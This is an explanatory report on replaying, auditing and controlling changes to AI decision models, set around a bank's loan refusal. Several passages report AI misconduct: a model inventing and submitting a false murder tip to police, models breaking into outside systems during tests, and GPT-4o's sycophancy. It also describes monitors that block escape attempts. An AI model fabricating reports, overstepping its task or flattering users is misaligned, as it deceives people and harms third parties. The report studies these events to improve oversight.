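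Some deterministic modes do not always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, in September 2026. They checked whether the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token matched to the last bit. Three of the four configurations passed every test on a Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every kind on a small Gemma model. In vLLM's mode, none of 90 comparisons matched when the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the raw scores may not change the chosen word, but it means that the server cannot guarantee the same answer.

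In its developers' tests, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The developers also proved mathematically that its scheduling and memory management cannot affect the scores, given some assumptions about the underlying software. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode in their tests but slower than SGLang's. They note that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the scores are correct.

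With these systems, a bank that runs its own language model can no longer reasonably blame rounding if it can't replay a decision. But it has to keep the old hardware and software as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues don't promise that results will match on different chips or software versions, and Qin and colleagues' definition assumes the platform stays the same. If the bank replaces its hardware between March and September, it may no longer be able to replay earlier decisions exactly, even though it still has every file.

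### When another company runs the model

A bank has much less control over a language model it uses over the internet. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. OpenAI also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters its setup in ways that may affect outputs. The fingerprint helps a bank notice a change but doesn't let it go back to the old setup. Microsoft warns in its documentation that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

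The provider can also replace the model. In his first study, Han gave the same 32 invented cases as in his second to four dated releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days. He ran each case three times per release and took the first release's most common answer as the original decision. The second release matched the original decision on every case. After that, agreement fell to 29 of the 32 cases (0.906).

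Every changed answer was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases also disagreed with the first on different cases, so a bank that tracked only the overall agreement rate would not have known which past decisions were affected. The new answers may well have been better, which would help future customers but not an auditor who needs to know why the bank acted as it did under the old release.

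Anthropic also withdrew the temperature setting, which replay can depend on. When Han asked Claude Opus 5 to run at a temperature of zero, the service returned a deprecation error. The service had never let customers set a random seed. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists the removal of temperature and two related settings among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. A bank could have recorded the temperature it used in March and be unable to request the same setting in September.

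The effect on repeatability seems to depend on the model. When Han set neither a temperature nor a seed, the small Llama model's repeatability fell from 1.000 to 0.831 with one agent and to 0.744 with ten. Claude Opus 5, which accepts neither setting, departed from its usual answer in only one of 960 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the temperature at zero and the release fixed, did so in one of 320 runs. Han rightly treats these two departures as counterexamples, not as estimates of a rate. The Opus 5 departure still matters because it changed a clear approval to a referral and gave a plausible reason, a single past delinquency. Someone who saw only that run would have had no reason to suspect that the model usually approved the case.

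For the Claude models, the figures suggest that a change of release is a bigger threat to replay than variation within a release, at least for short decisions like these. Three changed cases out of 32 is a small sample, but whatever the exact rate, customers cannot rerun a release once the provider retires it. Han advises firms in this position to run the model themselves or give it less authority.

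One provider's decision could also affect many lenders at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states. Two underwriting systems accounted for between 78% and 90% of automated decisions each year. If the owner updated one of these systems without keeping the old version, thousands of lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to replay their past decisions. The data do not show whether this has happened or how well the owners preserve old versions.

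### How an outsider can check which model made the decision

Because the bank reruns its own decisions, the applicant may suspect that it is using a model it chose after she complained. She could ask to see the model, but the bank may want to keep it secret from competitors and fraudsters.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars. Their aim was to show procedural regularity, which means that an organisation applied the same rule to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person. For a loan decision, the method works roughly as follows:

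1. Before taking applications, the bank combines its model file with a secret random number and runs both through a hash function. The result is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The bank publishes this string, which cryptographers call a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the model, but the bank cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.
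2. The bank scores the applicant with the committed model and gives her the result, along with the inputs it used.
3. If she challenges the decision, the bank produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data showing that the committed model, given her inputs, produces a score of 0.37. It doesn't reveal the model's weights.
4. She or an adviser checks the proof against the published string with ordinary software.

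If the procedure involves chance, the random seed needs similar protection. An official who runs a lottery could otherwise try thousands of seeds and use one that favours a friend. The organisation can prevent this by committing to a secret number in advance and combining it with a public random number that nobody could have predicted.

Proofs for language models still take a long time to generate. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu and colleagues reported proving a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in under 25 seconds. Those times might be acceptable for a few disputed decisions, but not for every application a large bank receives. A small credit model involves far less arithmetic, so its proofs should take much less time.

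These proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so developers have to convert the model's fractions first. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, which removes the rounding problem. But the converted model may give slightly different scores from the original, which can change decisions near the cutoff. The bank should therefore use the converted model for the real decisions as well, so that the proof applies to the model that scored the applicant.

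An easier option is to show the model to an auditor in confidence. The auditor recomputes the hash, confirms that it matches the published string, and reruns the decision. This takes little effort, but the applicant has to trust the auditor. With a hosted model, the bank doesn't have the weights, so only the provider could make the commitment or the proof. Outsiders can still send the service test questions and compare the answers over time. Fu and colleagues mention this as a way to catch a provider that has switched to a cheaper model. Rounding also changes answers, so a difference would be grounds for suspicion but wouldn't prove that the provider had switched models.

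A valid proof would show the applicant that the bank fixed its rule in advance and applied it to the inputs disclosed to her. She would know that no one at the bank had quietly changed her score or used a harsher model for her. The proof would not show whether the inputs were right or the rule was good. It would be just as valid if the bank had entered her monthly income as her annual income. A bank could also commit to a model that refuses everyone from her postcode, publish the commitment string on its website, and prove to each of them that it had followed the rule exactly.

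## What an audit trail records and what it can prove

Even if the bank proves that it followed its rule, the declined applicant may want to know who chose the cutoff of 0.40, whether anyone tested the model before it went live, and what the bank has changed since March. The bank cannot answer these questions by rerunning the model. It needs records made at the time, which many organisations keep badly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes companies with test results in one tool, settings in another and approvals in email threads, and proposes combining these in a single audit trail. The design is for language models, but most of it would work equally well for a credit model.

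### What goes into the trail

Small programs called emitters do most of the recording. The bank's engineers attach them to tools they already use, and an emitter writes an entry whenever something relevant happens. People add entries for decisions that software can't detect.

| Stage | What software records | What people record |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Versions of the data and code, training settings, test results | Permission to use the data |
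| Launch | Model version, settings, which customers get the new model, any return to an old version | Permission to launch, and any limits on it |
| Use | Times of requests and responses, blocked outputs, signs that the data have shifted, incidents | Decisions to fix, suspend or replace the model |

The human entries can be approvals, waivers or attestations. An approval permits something, such as a launch. A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, subject to a time limit or other conditions. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reason, the versions it applies to, any conditions, and links to documents such as a risk assessment.

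The design's most useful feature is that it records these decisions in the same log as the technical events. Say the bank normally requires a fairness test before a launch, but the test is running late. A manager signs a waiver that lets the new model score 5% of applications for 30 days. If the model is scoring every application on day 40, an auditor can see from the log that the bank has broken its own conditions. If the waiver were in an email and the percentage in a settings file, it's quite likely that nobody would ever compare them.

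Every entry has a timestamp and, where relevant, codes that identify the model, the dataset and the deployment. To investigate the March refusal, an auditor would select the entries for the deployment that scored the applicant and sort them by time. These would include the version in use that day, its settings, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. The auditor could also check whether the approval came before the launch, and list everything that changed between two releases. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some sectors could require an approval entry before any launch entry, a rule that software could check. When an auditor exports part of the trail, the export can be logged too, to record who looked at what.

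### A hash chain with three entries

An audit trail is poor evidence if the bank can quietly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link the entries with a hash function, the same tool that lets the bank commit to a model in advance. The hash of each entry depends on its content and on the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry i, $h_i$ is its hash, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Their software uses a standard function called SHA-256, which is too laborious to work out by hand. A toy version that shows the idea multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number from the new entry, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder. Its starting value is 1.

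| Entry | Number | Hash | Hash if someone changes 0.37 to 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank sets the cutoff at 0.40 | 40 | 47 | 47 |
| 2. The model scores the applicant at 0.37 and the bank declines her | 37 | 75 | 69 |
| 3. Version 15 of the model goes live | 15 | 55 | 13 |

For entry 2, the calculation is 7 × 47 + 37 = 366, which leaves a remainder of 75.

If the applicant complains and an employee changes the applicant's score in the log to 0.31 so that the refusal looks less marginal, an auditor who repeats the arithmetic will get 69 for entry 2, but the log has 75. If the employee replaces the 75 with 69, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash should be 13 and the log has 55. With the toy function, about one change in 97 would escape detection by chance. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that give the same value.

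An employee who controls the whole log can also replace the 55 with 13. All three hashes then match the altered entries, so the log passes the test. Someone outside the employee's control needs a copy of the original 55 to catch this. The bank could send the latest hash to its regulator or a public timestamping service every night, which would reveal nothing useful about the entries. Even then, the employee could rewrite the day's entries before the bank sent that night's hash.

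The outside copy is also needed to detect missing entries at the end of the log. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two hashes are still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain and checking any signatures confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. That claim is too strong for a log that only the bank holds, although they mention outside timestamping as an option. Digital signatures also help, because if a manager signs each approval with a key that only she holds, the employee can't rewrite her approval without her key.

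These checks cannot detect an event that was never logged. If an engineer raised the cutoff to 0.45 for an afternoon by editing the live system directly, the emitter might write nothing. The three hashes would then still be 47, 75 and 55, and the regulator's copy would match. An auditor could discover the change only from other evidence, such as letters refusing people who had scored 0.42.

### Four properties of a useful trail

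A hash chain is therefore evidence of integrity, which is only one of four properties that the bank's trail needs.

| Property | What it requires | How the bank could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed or deleted an entry since its creation | An employee changes 0.37 to 0.31 and recomputes every hash |
| Completeness | Every event that belongs in the trail is there | An engineer changes the cutoff without using the tool that writes to the log |
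| Accuracy | The entries are true | The system enters the applicant's monthly income as her annual income, and the log preserves the wrong figure |
| Being read | Someone examines the entries in time to act on them | A 30-day waiver runs out in April, and nobody notices until she complains in September |

Integrity gets the most technical attention, probably because mathematics can help with it. The other three depend mainly on how the organisation behaves. An intact hash chain can contain an attestation that testing is complete even if the person who wrote it never opened the test results.

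### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how much damage failures of this kind can do. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Although Horizon was not a decision model, the Post Office relied on its figures to accuse subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of losing or stealing money. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025, in the first volume of its findings, that about 1,000 people had been convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. The inquiry also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

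Some of the failures came out in a civil case that 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, brought against the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch.

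A hash chain would have been of limited help here. Fujitsu already sealed its audit files with checksums, a simpler relative of the hash chain, and verified them when it retrieved the data. But a seal only protects what was in the file when it was sealed. If a Fujitsu engineer added a transaction in a subpostmaster's name, the system would seal it along with the genuine ones. Signatures that identified each user would have been more useful.

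The records were also incomplete. Some Fujitsu staff had privileged access that gave them wide powers over the data. Until July 2015, the logs of this access recorded only when people logged on and off. An investigator could use those logs to establish that someone could have changed a branch's accounts on a certain day, but not whether they did.

Other records were wrong. In October 2015, a subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. When the screen appeared to freeze, the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. Its records showed that the branch had received £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short. The log accurately recorded Horizon's four entries, but only one delivery had taken place.

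In many cases, nobody consulted the most detailed records. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 subpostmasters in April 2021. For some of them, there was no sign that the Post Office had obtained the full audit data from Fujitsu before it prosecuted. One of these was Josephine Hamilton, who pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007 over a shortfall of about £36,000, even though the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

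Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. This made it easy not to check whether Horizon was working properly. A subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault, but most of it was in records held by Fujitsu. The 2025 report concludes that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the older version could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

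Records also helped to put things right. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the civil case. Once the claimants' expert could read it, the log became important evidence of bugs that could cause shortfalls. The records could be very useful, but only to someone who was looking for faults and had a court to enforce access.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed

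A more recent case involves a record that seems to have been intact and accurate, but that nobody acted on for months. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer, Anthropic, discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. (Anthropic gives the date of notification as 8 October, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, so the two organisations' records don't quite agree.)

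Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have", and describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal.

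The police also had a copy of the tip, but their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it. Both organisations held evidence of the event, but neither noticed it for ten weeks.

ABC News, Fortune and Bot Mutiny do not report what led Anthropic to find the tip. A live alarm would have gone off in July, and the police did not know about the tip, so Anthropic most likely came across it while reviewing stored transcripts of its models' work.

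Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where the company's models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The search found three. It missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

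Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it discovered the police tip. The tip may not have been among those transcripts, or it may have been there and been missed, because the review was meant to find break-ins and the model had only filled in a public form.

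A bank's trail would be much smaller, but it has the same problem. Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to generate millions of records, so people will need software to search them. The bank then has to know how often that software misses violations. It could test this by planting fake violations, such as an expired waiver or a launch without approval, in a copy of the log and counting how many the software finds.

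It's better still to intervene before the event is over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Similarly, the bank's software could refuse to launch a model without a valid approval. This would help applicants more than even an excellent record of an unauthorised launch.

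### Sequence without cause

Even a trail with all four properties would not explain the applicant's score. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can establish the order of events, but not that one caused another. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The trail would identify the version, settings and approvals, but the bank would still have to study other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

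The order of events can also be misleading. If a bank's new model goes live on Monday and refusals in one postcode double on Tuesday, the model might be the cause. But a credit bureau might have changed its reports on the same day, or an advertisement might have attracted a different group of applicants. The trail cannot show which of these caused the increase, but it helps the bank decide what to test. If the bank has kept both versions of the model, it can run Tuesday's applications through the old one. If the old version refuses just as many, the new model did not cause the increase.

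The trail's value to the declined applicant therefore varies a lot across the five jobs that explanations do:

| Job | What a good trail provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | The inputs the bank used, if it kept them, so that she can spot a wrong income figure | Whether the model learned a false pattern |
| Reconstructing what happened | The data, version, settings and people behind the refusal | Very little, provided that the trail is complete and accurate |
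| Contesting a decision | Evidence of broken procedures, such as an expired waiver | Grounds for disputing the score itself |
| Justifying the decision rule | Who approved the cutoff, and the reason they gave | Whether it was a good reason |
| Showing what would change the outcome | The model version on which to test changes | The answer, until someone runs those tests |

The trail is better than an explanation for reconstructing what happened. A faithful account of how her debt and income produced 0.37 would not reveal that the bank had launched the model without approval. But the trail alone is almost useless for the last job, because she could read every entry from January to September and still not know whether paying off $2,000 would help.

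Contesting the decision is the hardest of the five to judge. If the log shows that the bank scored her with a version of the model it had approved only for credit cards, she has a strong argument and doesn't need to understand the model. If the bank followed its procedure, the log mostly helps the bank prove that it did.

### Cost, privacy and control

Recording takes fairly little work. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to test their design, and engineers can connect it to a common training tool with a few lines of code. Managers enter approvals and waivers by answering prompts, without having to touch the bank's software. The bank faces more work and expense later, when it has to store the records, keep the codes consistent across many systems, and pay people to investigate what the searches turn up.

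The most useful details in an audit trail are often the most sensitive. When a model is in use, the library stores a hash of each request and response and hides any preview of the text by default. The hash lets the bank show that an application in its files is the one the model scored. But nobody can recover the application from the hash, so if the bank deletes the file after six months, it cannot replay the decision or let the applicant check her income figure.

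The bank could instead put the whole application in the log, but then it would be difficult to delete her data without breaking the chain. A sensible compromise is to keep the hash in the chain and the application in a separate store with tighter access, so the bank can delete the application and the chain still works. Hashing offers less protection for short records, though. If the only possible responses are "approve" and "decline", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the record before hashing solves this.

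Detailed logs also record what employees do. A bank could use them to check how many applications each loan officer handles in an hour, which has little to do with accountability to applicants. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers or customers. They want organisations to collect as little personal information as possible and to audit access to the logs.

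Who controls that access matters more. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies that build and use the models. Unless the law requires otherwise, the bank decides what to log, how long to keep it and who can see it. In the Horizon case, this kind of control let the Post Office prosecute people while its supplier held the evidence that might have cleared them. Anthropic chose to publish the police tip. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed that decision but argued that it underlined the need for independent third-party verification.

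Outsiders can sometimes verify a claim without the full log. Under the proposed design, a software vendor could give the bank's auditor a signed reference to an entry, along with the model version and a hash of the model file. The auditor could then confirm that the bank was running the version it had approved, without seeing the vendor's training data. This would help the auditor much more than the applicant, who would still need someone to tell her what the records meant.

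### Evidence on whether trails change behaviour

A trail might also prevent mistakes, because a manager who has to sign a waiver and give a reason may think harder about the decision. There is little evidence of this yet. Ojewale and colleagues showed that their software can record the events but left its effect on people to future research. They suggest studying how developers, auditors and regulators use the records, and running field experiments to see whether the possibility of an audit changes what people do.

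Horizon and the police tip are evidence that records can help investigators once somebody looks at them. Neither shows that keeping records made anyone more careful. It could even have the opposite effect if managers who expect an audit write vaguer reasons or settle difficult questions by phone. A large bank could test this fairly easily by telling a random half of its model teams that an auditor will read every waiver within a week. It could then compare how many waivers each half signs, how many of those run past their limits, and how many launches go ahead with no entry in the log. It would have to count those launches from another source.

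## Documentation and control of changes

The declined applicant's adviser could learn from a good audit trail that version 15 of the bank's model went live in April, and who approved it. Change control is meant to give the approver good grounds for that decision. It has to cover much more than the model file, because people in several departments can alter what happens to an application, and many of them wouldn't describe their work as changing the model.

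| Part of the system | A change the bank might make | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Treating a missing income figure as zero | Software engineers |
| Weights | Retraining with a new random seed | Data scientists |
| Training data | Adding last year's borrowers | Data scientists |
| Prompts, if the bank uses a language model | Asking for shorter answers | A product manager |
| Threshold | Raising the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.42 | The credit committee |
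| Serving software | Spreading requests differently across servers | Infrastructure staff or an outside supplier |

### One change from request to rollback

Suppose the bank's data scientists want to retrain the model because they now have data on more borrowers. Han refitted a small credit model on a third more data, which gives realistic figures for such a change.

The data scientists start with a written request that describes the change, the reason for it, what will stay the same and how to undo it. Han's refit changed only the data, which makes any later problem much easier to trace. By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes in one update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered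 users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

Next, the data scientists run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past applications that neither version was trained on. Han's two versions ranked people almost equally well, and a manager who saw only that result would have no reason to hesitate. But 23 of the 1,937 test applicants, or 1.2%, got a different decision. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would decide nearly 1,200 of them differently. The test report should therefore list the changed decisions as well as the accuracy.

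Someone who didn't build the model then reviews the results, and might check whether the changed decisions fall mostly on one group. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which Singapore's authorities helped to write, suggests a validation team separate from the one that built the model. It adds that neither team can end a project alone, even over strong concerns, though both can test further. That seems too weak for a live lending model, where the reviewer should at least be able to delay a release.

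Before OpenAI launched its update, for example, some of its expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company launched it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

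If the reviewer is satisfied, a named manager approves the change and the bank releases it in stages, perhaps starting with 5% of applications. A staged release is a good way to catch a crash or a sudden jump in refusals, but it can easily miss subtler problems. At 100,000 applications a year, a two-week trial on 5% of them would include only two or three changed decisions, and nobody would know for months which borrowers would default.

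Rollback means going back to the old version, which the bank must have kept ready to run. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A bank might restore its old model just as fast, but refusal letters based on the new version's scores would already have gone out. The bank would have to use its log to find everyone the new version had scored and score them again.

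### Case 2270 and the value of an old version

In Han's refit, the risk score for the applicant in case 2270 fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which changed the decision from denial to referral. The policy was to approve applicants who scored below 0.45, deny those at 0.55 or above, and refer anyone in between.

A refit can change a decision only if the score moves further than its distance from the nearest cutoff:

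$$|p_2 - p_1| > d$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new scores, and $d$ is the distance from the old score to the cutoff. For case 2270, $d$ was 0.0080 and the score moved by 0.0092. Moving the cutoffs would not have solved the problem, because some applicants will be close to any cutoff a lender chooses. Han tried all 39 pairs of cutoffs that a grid in steps of 0.05 allowed, and every pair led to at least 14 changed decisions, with a median of 21.

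If applicant 2270 complained after the refit, a lender that had kept only the new version could still explain the new score faithfully. That explanation would show why the lender would refer the application today, when the applicant wanted to know why the lender had denied it, though it might be mistaken for a proper answer to the complaint.

Han could reproduce the denial and test the stated reasons only because the old version still existed. This is the best argument for archiving versions of a black-box model. A bank that can't explain its neural network today may have better tools in five years, but it can use them to explain an old refusal only if it has kept the network that made it.

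Documents about a model can't replace records of its decisions. The World Economic Forum's companion recommends a registry of relevant documents, mainly to pass knowledge from one group of staff to the next. Han argues that stored prompts and model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) are not enough for systems built from AI agents. For those, a firm should keep the messages between agents as well as everything it would need to replay a single model's decision.

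The bank needs to keep every model version it used to decide a real case, including one that scored 5% of applications for two weeks before a rollback. It also needs to know which version scored each applicant, which is harder during staged releases because two versions are live on the same day.

### Changes that got past review

Change control fails if people can bypass it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives with each user's question. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions.

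Grok's developer, xAI, called this an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement and notes that xAI did not name anyone or say exactly what had changed. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

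xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour in February too, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. And in July, less than two months after the company promised its new checks, Grok posted replies with Nazi references. This time xAI blamed an update to code elsewhere in the system, which had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) has the company's account). A rule that people must review edits to the prompt may not catch a code change that alters the instructions indirectly.

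The prompt history that xAI published was also incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed in July never appeared in it. xAI was updating the history by hand, and Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. xAI was still more open than some of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their frontier systems.

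Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 without anyone having to bypass a review. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company balanced its traffic unintentionally sent more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

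A repair exposed another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. The following August, engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which made the software pick badly wrong tokens at certain batch sizes. Better notes on the workaround wouldn't have warned the engineers, because nobody had known about this second effect.

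Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups all missed the faults. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with a standard change to load balancing. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

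A lender that used such a service could run a daily repeatability test on its own fixed cases, since a changed answer can reveal a change that nobody announced. The test would still often miss faults. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, then on 45% of days none of 100 test cases would go there. On the other days, a misrouted case might still get the right answer, and the fault would go unnoticed.

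Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final reply. The company released it on 16 April after several weeks of tests showed no sign of harm. Investigators later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

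In the same period, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave it to two of its models to review, with the surrounding code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves, about chatbots and programming tools rather than loans. But a bank can still learn from them that tests on fixed cases mostly find the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. For example, the 1,937 applications in Han's study would not reveal a problem that affects only self-employed people if none of the applicants were self-employed.

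### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, medical regulators already review some changes to AI before anyone makes them. Makers of AI-enabled devices can include a predetermined change control plan when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final version of which came out in August 2025. The guidance recommends three parts for the plan, which a maker of breast-screening software might fill in like this:

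| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the software each year on more mammograms |
| The methods for developing, testing and releasing them | Run both versions on the same 5,000 stored examinations, and release the new one only if it finds at least as many cancers with no more false alarms |
| An assessment of their impact | A new version may send different women to a second radiologist, so compare those women's results separately |

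If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new submission for each one. Other changes may still need a submission, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points to a flowchart in the guidance for deciding which ones do. The FDA added a section on version control to the guidance in December 2024, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024).

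The plan's main strength is that the maker commits to its tests before it knows how the new version will perform, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning because other results look good. The main weakness is that the FDA authorises versions that don't exist yet. If the 5,000 stored examinations include few women under 50, a version that performs badly on that group will still pass.

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the team saw this as a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

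A bank could adopt the same idea without waiting for a regulator. Its plan might allow a refit every quarter with the same inputs and cutoffs, if accuracy holds up and no more than 2% of decisions change on a fixed set of cases. Han's refit would pass this test. The plan should also specify what happens to the people whose decisions change, and require the bank to keep the old version. For AI agents, Han would go further and require a firm to renew the agents' authority after any material change to the model, the arrangement of agents or the available settings, because a yearly review could come months too late.

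### Why a model was built the way it was

A change request also records why people wanted the model to work as it does, which nobody could learn from the model itself. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of machine learning, made such records central to their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*.

"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" separates two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. Most explanation methods deal only with inscrutability. Suppose a bank switches to an interpretable model, and an applicant learns that she lost points because she filled in the form at 2 a.m. She now knows how the model works, but she will still want to know why the time of day should matter.

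People tend to fill this gap with a story. Perhaps people who apply at night work shifts or are desperate for money. A plausible story makes the rule seem reasonable, but people can find one for a bad rule and may not find an obvious one for a sound rule. Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know how the model's developers defined what it should predict, which data and inputs they chose, and what trade-offs they made. Developers can document this process as easily for a black box as for a simple model, which makes it especially relevant to PDPC's proposal.

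OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update shows what such records can explain. The update added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A complete description of the network's calculations would show how it produced flattering answers, but not that its developers had started rewarding it for pleasing users.

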